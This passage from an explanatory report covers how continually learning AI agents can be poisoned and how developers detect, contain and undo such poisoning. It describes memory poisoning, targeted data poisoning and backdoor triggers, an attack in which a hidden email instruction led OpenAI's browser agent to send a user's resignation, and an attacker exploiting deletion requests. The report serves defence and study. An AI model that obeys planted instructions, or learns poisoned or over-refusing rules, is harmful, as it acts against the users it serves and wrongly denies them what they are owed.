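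To test a new message, the method trains one small filter on 20 existing messages and another on the same 20 plus the new one. It compares their mistakes on 50 other messages, repeats this five times with different samples, and rejects the new message if adding it causes too many extra mistakes on average. Each attack message reduced the number of legitimate messages classified correctly by an average of at least 6.8, while ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4. A threshold between these two values rejected every attack message and none of the 120 ordinary ones.

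The method failed against an attack aimed at one future email. For example, a contractor who wants a customer's filter to block a rival's bid can send the customer spam that contains the rival's name and products. When the attacker guessed 30% of the words in the target email, the attack changed how the filter classified 60% of the targets. The test missed the attack because the bid had not arrived yet and so was not among the 50 messages.

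Larger tests have the same weakness. In the landslide example, 200 of the 10 million interactions are genuine landslide claims, or one in 50,000. A random test set of 1,000 cases has a 98% chance of containing none of them. The company would need about 150,000 cases for a 95% chance of including at least one. It can add landslide claims deliberately, but if the poisoned lesson applies only to a particular village, the agent could still pass hundreds of them.

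*Defending Against Adversarial Denial-of-Service Data Poisoning Attacks* (2021) notes that the method also needs a lot of computation and can overfit when the dataset is small compared with the number of features. These problems are worse for language models. Hillel and colleagues needed up to an hour to train a model on 2,000 ratings, so retraining without each rating in turn could take 2,000 hours, and the effect of a single rating would probably be too small to measure. Testing whole batches takes less computation, but Clarke and colleagues' poisoned examples could look harmless until someone added clean data.

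Written memories are easier to test because developers can run the agent with and without a note. Gao and colleagues did this to find which memories had caused wrong answers. When they removed the poisoned memories and repeated the question, between 89% and 96% of the answers that had served the attacker became correct, depending on the type of attack. The comparison worked so well because the researchers had designed the attacks and knew which questions to ask. A defender who doesn't know the attacker's target may never ask the question that reveals the poison. If the memory is a written rule, the defender can at least derive questions from its wording, as the breadth test for SED's rules does.

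### Recreating the failure

A company can also refuse to learn directly from anything an outsider supplies. It treats an event in the field as a lead, recreates the failure in a sandbox, and learns only from the recreated version.

Suppose guests complain that the agent refuses refunds when a landslide blocks the road. Employees write their own conversations about invented landslides and run them on a closed copy of the booking system. Because they made up each case, they know whether the road was open and can work out the right answer from the company's policy. If the agent fails, the fault is real, and they can train the agent on their own conversations. They also need similar cases in which the guest deserves no refund, or the agent may learn to refund anyone who mentions a landslide.

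With this method, the attacker's wording never reaches the training data, dishonest ratings have no effect, and three hundred false reports produce no more training examples than one. Employees don't need to know whether a particular guest told the truth, because they can teach the agent to check the road authority's notices before it pays, which is useful either way.

Recreating a failure does not guarantee that the system will learn a good lesson from it. The attack on SED would pass this check because the agent did obey the hidden instruction, but the resulting rule could still be too broad. Attackers can also influence which faults employees investigate and waste their time with false leads. Rare faults are easy to miss, since if the agent fails in 1% of attempts, there is a 37% chance of seeing no failure in 100 attempts, and it takes about 300 attempts to reduce that chance to 5%.

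Developers can also invent attacks instead of waiting for real ones. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company does this for its Atlas browser agent, which reads pages and clicks on the user's behalf. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model as an attacker. The attacker proposes a hidden instruction, and a simulator runs the browser agent on it and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker uses this record to improve the instruction, repeating the process several times before producing a final version. Access to the agent's full reasoning gives OpenAI's attacker an advantage over outsiders, who cannot see it.

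In one attack found this way, the user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, but the agent read a malicious email in the inbox and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI trained the agent on attacks that its attacker had found and released the new version to all Atlas users. It reports that some of the attack strategies had not appeared in its human testing or in outside reports. But it doesn't give attack success rates from before and after the training, or any figures for over-refusal, so its account doesn't show how much protection the method adds.

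Attacks that developers create themselves are useful training material because outsiders cannot poison them directly and the developers know what each one was meant to achieve. However, an agent may learn to resist only attacks similar to those it has seen. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tested standing instructions that an optimisation program had refined against evasive attacks on memory. With these instructions in place, the evasive attacks succeeded only 6.2% of the time on Kimi-K2.6 and 0.4% on DeepSeek-v4, but a stronger attack reached 64.6% and 21.8%. The refined instructions did not stop the models from saving memories when users directly asked them to.

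Recreating real events can partly fill this gap, because a real attacker may try something that the developer's attacker never found. OpenAI says it can also imitate techniques from real attacks and feed them into the same process, which is close to treating an event as a lead.

Neither method covers a failure that developers cannot imagine or recreate, such as one that depended on a month of conversation and an outage at a partner company. Jin and Lee most want systems to learn from such surprises, so a company that relies on recreated failures gives up part of the antifragile ideal. It can still keep the record and send similar cases to an employee until someone recreates the failure.

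### Five hundred failures from forty accounts

Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2025) reviewed 274 papers in *A Survey on Agentic Security* and found that no single defence strategy did well on every important count, and that stronger protection consistently took more time and computation. A company therefore has to combine safeguards. In an invented case, the rental company's agent refuses 500 refunds in one day to guests who say a cancelled ferry kept them from reaching an island. All 500 complaints come from 40 accounts, and each ends with a thumbs-down.

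**Provenance.** The labels show that the guests supplied all the evidence. In 60 conversations, the agent also read a web page, linked by the guest, claiming that the company always refunds ferry cancellations. Neither a guest nor a web page can set company policy, so the software does not let the agent write a rule and keeps the conversations as reports for employees to examine.

**Account limits.** Counting one report per account leaves 40 reports. Of these accounts, 28 are new and share three payment cards, so the software counts them as three. Adding the other 12 gives 15 reports. The new accounts look suspicious, but a tour operator could have opened them for real customers, and 15 reports are enough to justify an investigation.

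The content filter flags nothing because most of the messages are ordinary complaints. Employees should not treat the lack of flags as evidence that the complaints are true.

**Effect on a trusted set.** An employee proposes a rule to refund anyone who reports a cancelled ferry. The agent's accuracy on 2,000 trusted past cases stays at 96% with the rule, but none of those cases involves a ferry. So the employee adds 20 cases in which the ferry was cancelled and 20 in which it ran. With the rule, the agent refunds all 40 guests, including the 20 who aren't owed a refund, so the company rejects the rule.

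**Recreation.** Without the rule, the agent refuses a refund in 17 of the 20 invented cancellations, so it has a real fault regardless of who sent the complaints. The employee writes a narrower rule that tells the agent to check the ferry operator's notices and pay only if they confirm the cancellation. With this rule, on 40 new cases, the agent pays 19 of the 20 guests who deserve a refund and none of the others.

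The company accepts the narrower rule for release testing and keeps all 500 conversations out of the training data. It decides the original refund claims separately, using the ferry operator's notice for that day. If the notice shows that the ferry ran, the company can refuse all 500 refunds and still correct the fault that the false claims exposed.

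## Releasing, watching and undoing what was learned

The narrower ferry rule has passed the rental company's admission tests, but those tests included only past cases and cases that employees wrote. Real guests write differently, and the ferry operator's notices may be late or missing. A careful company therefore tries a new version on some live traffic before giving it to everyone, and keeps the old version ready so it can switch back if something goes wrong.

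### Trying a new version on real requests

In silent parallel running, often called shadow mode, the old version keeps answering guests while the new one receives a copy of every request. The software stores the new version's answers without sending them. Employees then look at the requests on which the two versions disagree. They might find that the new version refuses every claim when the ferry operator's website is down. They can't find out how guests would react to the new answers, because no guest sees them. The comparison also gets less reliable after the first message of a conversation, because the guest's later messages respond to the old version's answers.

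Releasing the new version to a small share of users also shows how they react, and confines any harm to them. If the company handles 10,000 requests a day and sends 1% of them to the new version for three days, that version answers 300 requests. A fault that affects one request in 100 has a 95% chance of appearing at least once. A fault confined to landslide claims, which make up one request in 50,000, has a 0.6% chance. The trial can also let an attacker try the new version early. If the company picks accounts at random, someone with 40 accounts has a 33% chance of getting at least one into the 1%.

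Comparing two groups of users can mislead a company when the groups compete for the same things. Suppose the agent may offer stranded guests another house. If the new version gives its guests the last available houses, the old version's guests do worse, and the new version looks better than it is. A switchback test avoids this by switching a whole region back and forth between the versions and comparing the periods. Lyft used this method because a driver sent to one rider is unavailable to others. Behdin and colleagues recommend that companies keep testing after release if their systems keep learning, and cite Lyft's switchback tests as an example.

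Effects can still carry over from one period to the next, since a house given away in the morning is still occupied in the afternoon. The test can also be too slow. Lyft's took a month, and a company that releases a new version every two hours would release about 360 versions in that time.

### Why a narrow lesson passes

All of these tests depend on the requests people happen to send while the test is running. An attacker who has planted a backdoor can wait until the full release to use its trigger. A narrow bias may appear earlier, but it will barely change the average score.

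Suppose the old version handles 96% of requests correctly, and the new one is just as good except that it gets every landslide claim wrong, which lowers its accuracy to 95.998%. In a trial of 10,000 requests, chance alone typically moves the measured accuracy by about 0.2 percentage points, a hundred times as much as the poison does. The company would need about 1.5 billion requests for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a standard statistical test.

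Broad poisoning is much easier to detect. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) altered 1,250 of 50,000 training images to lower an image classifier's overall accuracy. Accuracy fell to 70%, compared with 89% for a classifier trained without the altered images. Any of the release tests would catch a drop that large.

A company has a better chance of noticing a narrow lesson if it counts important actions by type. If it normally pays two landslide refunds a week, thirty in one week will stand out, even though they make up only 0.04% of its traffic. An attacker who claims one extra refund a week may still escape notice. To detect over-refusal, the company needs to separately count the legitimate tasks completed, because a wrongly refused guest costs it nothing that day and may simply give up.

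### A two-hour cycle and a two-week cycle

A company that waits longer between updates has more time to find poison before the system learns from it. But it also leaves real faults open for longer. The following invented example compares a release every two hours with one every two weeks. It assumes that:

- a hostile or honest report is equally likely to arrive at any point in the cycle, and the next release includes whatever the system learned from it;
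- employees recognise a hostile report exactly three days after it arrives, whether or not the system has learned from it yet;
- they can remove the poison immediately once they recognise it;
- an honest report leads to a correct repair in the next release.

With the two-hour cycle, a hostile report takes effect after an hour on average. The poison is then live for 71 hours before anyone recognises it, and by that time the company has released 36 versions. With the two-week cycle, employees catch the poison before release unless it arrived in the last three days of the cycle. The chance of that is 3 in 14, and the poison is then live for a day and a half on average. Averaged over all cases, it is live for about 8 hours.

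| | Two-hour cycle | Two-week cycle | Two-hour cycle with a three-day hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that poison goes live | 100% | 21% | 0% |
| Average time that poison is live | 71 hours | 8 hours | 0 hours |
| Average time that a real fault stays open | 1 hour | 7 days | 3 days and 1 hour |

If poison and an ordinary fault do the same damage per day, the two-hour cycle does less harm overall unless poisonings outnumber real faults by more than about 2.6 to 1. If poison does ten times as much damage per day, one poisoning for every three real faults is enough to make the two-week cycle the less harmful choice.

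The last column shows a compromise in which the company still releases every two hours but holds each report for three days before the system learns from it. This wouldn't suit Cursor Tab, whose training method requires data from the latest version of the model.

The second assumption matters most. If employees can recognise poison only by its effects in live use, and recognising it takes three days, the poison is live for three days under all three arrangements, so waiting helps only if someone examines the evidence in the meantime.

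### Going back to an earlier version

The simplest way to undo a bad lesson is to restore a version saved before the system learned it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. This works even if nobody understands what the poison did to the weights. But the company has to know when the poison arrived, and it loses everything the system has learned since. In the example with a release every two hours, going back three days also discards the legitimate repairs from 36 releases.

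A company that restores an earlier version of the model also has to remove the poisoned reports from the training data, or the model will learn from them again at the next update. If the agent's memory, filters or any reward model learned from the same reports, the company has to restore those too. It should also check which old weaknesses will return with the earlier version. An attacker who knew of one might even try to provoke a false alarm to get the vulnerable version restored.

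Behdin and colleagues want operators to have a fallback policy, but they also advise developers to treat saved models as "evolving rather than versioned artifacts". A company that takes this advice too literally could be left with only a poisoned copy. A slow attack is especially hard to undo by restoring a saved model, since the last clean version may be months old.

### Deleting a memory and what came from it

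Software can delete a written lesson instantly, but that may not undo its effects, because the agent may already have copied the lesson, merged it with others or acted on it. Suppose a guest's false story leads the rental agent to write that ferry notices are unreliable. The software merges this note with two honest ones into a guideline to ignore the notices. The agent follows the guideline, pays a claim without checking it and records that the guest was satisfied. Deleting the first note leaves both the guideline and the record of its apparent success. The guideline may also persist through ordinary use, as the poisoned rule in SED did.

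To delete the lesson properly, the software also has to find the lessons derived from it. It removes the hostile note, finds every lesson that lists the note as a source, then finds the lessons that list those lessons as sources, and so on. It can delete any of these lessons that has no other source. If a lesson also has legitimate sources, the software rewrites it from those alone, and the new version has to pass the same admission tests as any other lesson.

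This works only if the software recorded the sources when it wrote each lesson, and it is hard to decide what counts as a source. An agent may have ten notes in its context when it writes an eleventh. If the software lists all ten, a single hostile note can soon appear to be a direct or indirect source of much of the memory, most of which it never influenced. If the software lists only the notes that the agent mentions, it may miss one that influenced the new note. For important lessons, developers could rerun the task without the suspect note and see whether the agent still reaches the same conclusion.

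Deleting notes also does nothing to a model whose weights have since been trained on conversations that those notes shaped.

### Removing data from a trained model

Developers can remove the influence of chosen data by retraining the model without it, but this is very expensive for a large model. Machine unlearning methods aim for the same result by adjusting the trained model. Much of the research began with privacy requests, in which a person asks a company to delete their data and the company knows exactly which records to remove.

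Pawelczyk and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods on a poisoned image classifier and a poisoned version of GPT-2, a small, old language model that they had trained to judge whether film reviews were positive. They gave each method every poisoned example, which made the task easier than it would be in practice, and allowed it up to 10% of the computation used for the original training.

No method removed every kind of poison. The table shows results for the attack that damages the image classifier's overall performance, using 750 poisoned images.

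| Treatment of the poisoned classifier | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Full retraining without the poison | 89% |
| More training on the remaining clean images | 88% |
| SCRUB, which moves the model away from its old answers on the poison | 85% |
| More training of the last layers only | 71% |
| Retraining the last layers from scratch | 50% |
| Gradient ascent, which reverses the training step on the poison | 10% |

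Three of these treatments left the classifier less accurate than it was after the poisoning. With ten classes, random guessing would be 10% accurate. More training on clean images nearly repaired the general damage but typically failed against targeted attacks, even though overall accuracy stayed high. A company that judged the repair by average accuracy could wrongly conclude that it had worked.

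The researchers suggest two reasons for these failures and support them with experiments on simpler models. First, removing poison requires a larger change to the weights than removing the same number of ordinary examples, so a method with a limited budget may stop too early. Second, the required change lies in a different direction from the changes that clean examples produce, so more training on clean data may leave the effect of the poison untouched.

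They also showed that a common test of unlearning is too lenient. The test uses the model's errors to infer whether a given example was in its training data, and most of the eight methods did well on it. For a stricter test, the researchers added faint random noise to some training examples, kept a copy of the noise, and then applied an unlearning method to remove those examples. If the model's sensitivity to small changes in its input still matched the stored noise, some influence remained. By this measure, none of the methods had fully removed the examples. A developer could plant similar harmless markers to check whether its own deletion procedure works.

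### Whether newer methods do better

Real defenders seldom find all the poison. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* found that when 1% of the training data was manipulated, even full retraining could fail if only 80% of the manipulated data had been identified, because the other 20% was still there. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) reports that existing methods get rapidly worse when less than 80% is identified. The number left behind may matter more than the percentage found. If an attacker planted 500 documents and the company removed half, the remaining 250 would be as many as Souly and colleagues needed for their backdoor.

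One exception in the 80% study was a method that weakens the weights most closely tied to the known poison. It removed a simple image backdoor after the researchers had identified only 10% of the poisoned examples. Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025), in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, explain why such methods work only in some cases. Examples that share a trigger tend to affect the same few weights, so defenders can find those weights from a sample. Random labelling errors have nothing in common, so finding some of them gives little information about the rest. But a shared trigger also means that a few missed examples are enough to teach the model the whole pattern again.

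REM adds new neurons to the model, steers the effect of the corrupted data into them and then switches them off. It was the only method in the study that did well on both shared triggers and random errors when between 10% and 100% of the corrupted data had been identified. The tests used image classifiers, so they don't show whether REM would work on a chatbot.

Other recent methods need different information:

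- Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025), in *Subtract the Corruption*, deal with cases where the training data is gone. They train the model briefly on new examples of the suspected corruption, measure how the weights move, and then move the original weights in the opposite direction. The developer must already know what kind of corruption to imitate.
- *Revisiting the Past* (2025) uses earlier saved versions of a language model to estimate and counteract the effect of chosen data. It often did better than other unlearning methods, but the developer must have kept those versions and know which data to remove.
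- Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2026), in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, train a model to give the same answer with and without a trigger. This reduced the effect of triggers in tests on text classifiers, including some built on models with about 7 billion weights. The developer needs to know the trigger or reconstruct it.

Chapagain and colleagues designed their method to avoid a problem called trigger shifting. Gradient ascent makes the attacker's chosen answer less likely, and therefore the other answers more likely, but the model can still react to the trigger. If a phrase once made the rental agent pay a claim, the repaired agent might refuse every claim that contains it. The agent would pass a test that counted only false payments, but the targeted attack would have become an availability attack.

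The newer methods therefore outperform the 2024 methods under particular conditions, but none of these studies shows that a developer can reliably remove unknown poison from a large chatbot without retraining it.

An attacker can also exploit the deletion process. *Hidden Poison* (Di, Douglas and colleagues) describes an attacker who submits poisoned data along with other data that hides its effect, then asks the company to delete the data hiding it, so that the poison takes effect. The company should therefore test the model after a deletion, as it would after any other update, before releasing it.

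### Why undoing depends on records

Retraining can remove examples exactly if the developer prepared for it. Abdullah X (2025), in *Unlearning at Scale*, recorded the order of the training examples, the random seeds and the learning rates, and saved the model at intervals. To delete some examples, the software goes back to a version saved before the first of them was used and repeats the rest of the training with those examples left blank. On a model with 2.8 billion weights, the result matched a separate run without the deleted examples bit for bit.

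The records take up little space, but repeating the training can take almost as much computation as the original run. If 300 poisoned examples are scattered at random through a training run, the first will appear, on average, 0.3% of the way through, so the developer has to repeat the other 99.7%. If they all arrived on the last day of a two-week run, repeating that day is enough. Short, sudden attacks therefore take much less computation to undo than slow ones.

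Developers must start keeping these records before anything goes wrong, because they generally cannot reconstruct them later. For each release, the rental company would need to record which version it was built on, which reports went into it and in what order. It would also need to record the account and channel each report came from, and the reports and notes behind each written lesson. If the company later discovers that a group of accounts was hostile, it can find the first release that used their reports, restore the one before it and retrain on the remaining reports. Without these records, it has to guess how far back to go, and may restore a version that is already poisoned or discard months of good lessons.

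Records cannot identify a hostile account that nobody suspects. The company may also have to delete conversations for privacy reasons, and then it cannot use them to repeat the training. Abdullah X's system can keep a deleted example's identifier without its content, which preserves the order of examples in the training run.

### What the rules require

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, covers continued learning in "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or form part of a medical device. A holiday-refund agent would probably fall outside it. Providers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release must eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must address any such feedback loops. The article also calls for measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning.

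As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect in July, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by use, such as recruitment, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The exemption does not specify whether many small updates from continued learning can add up to a significant change.

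Article 15 leaves the developer to choose the admission tests, the length of the release cycle and the method of undoing a lesson. Technical standards should eventually give more detail, and a company that follows them will be legally presumed to comply. But European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one standard had appeared, on quality management, with the rest still in development.

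In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical AI seek approval for future changes. In its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the FDA asks for a plan that describes the changes, gives the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and assesses their effects. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new submission for each one. According to Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, the plan's update procedures include monitoring in real use and criteria for returning to an earlier version, and a table links each change to the methods that support it.

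This version of the guidance dates from August 2025. The FDA had already released a final version by February 2025, when *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025) noted that it differed little from the draft. The law firm Knobbe Martens quotes the agency's statement that guidance documents "do not establish legally enforceable responsibilities". The manufacturer proposes the changes, the tests and the limits, and the FDA decides whether they are adequate.

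Such a plan suits a hospital scanner whose manufacturer expects to retrain it on images from new machines. It is less useful for unexpected failures, because the manufacturer cannot describe in advance a change it did not foresee needing. If such a failure calls for a change outside the plan, the manufacturer has to consider whether it needs a new submission, and patients may have to wait longer for the repair.
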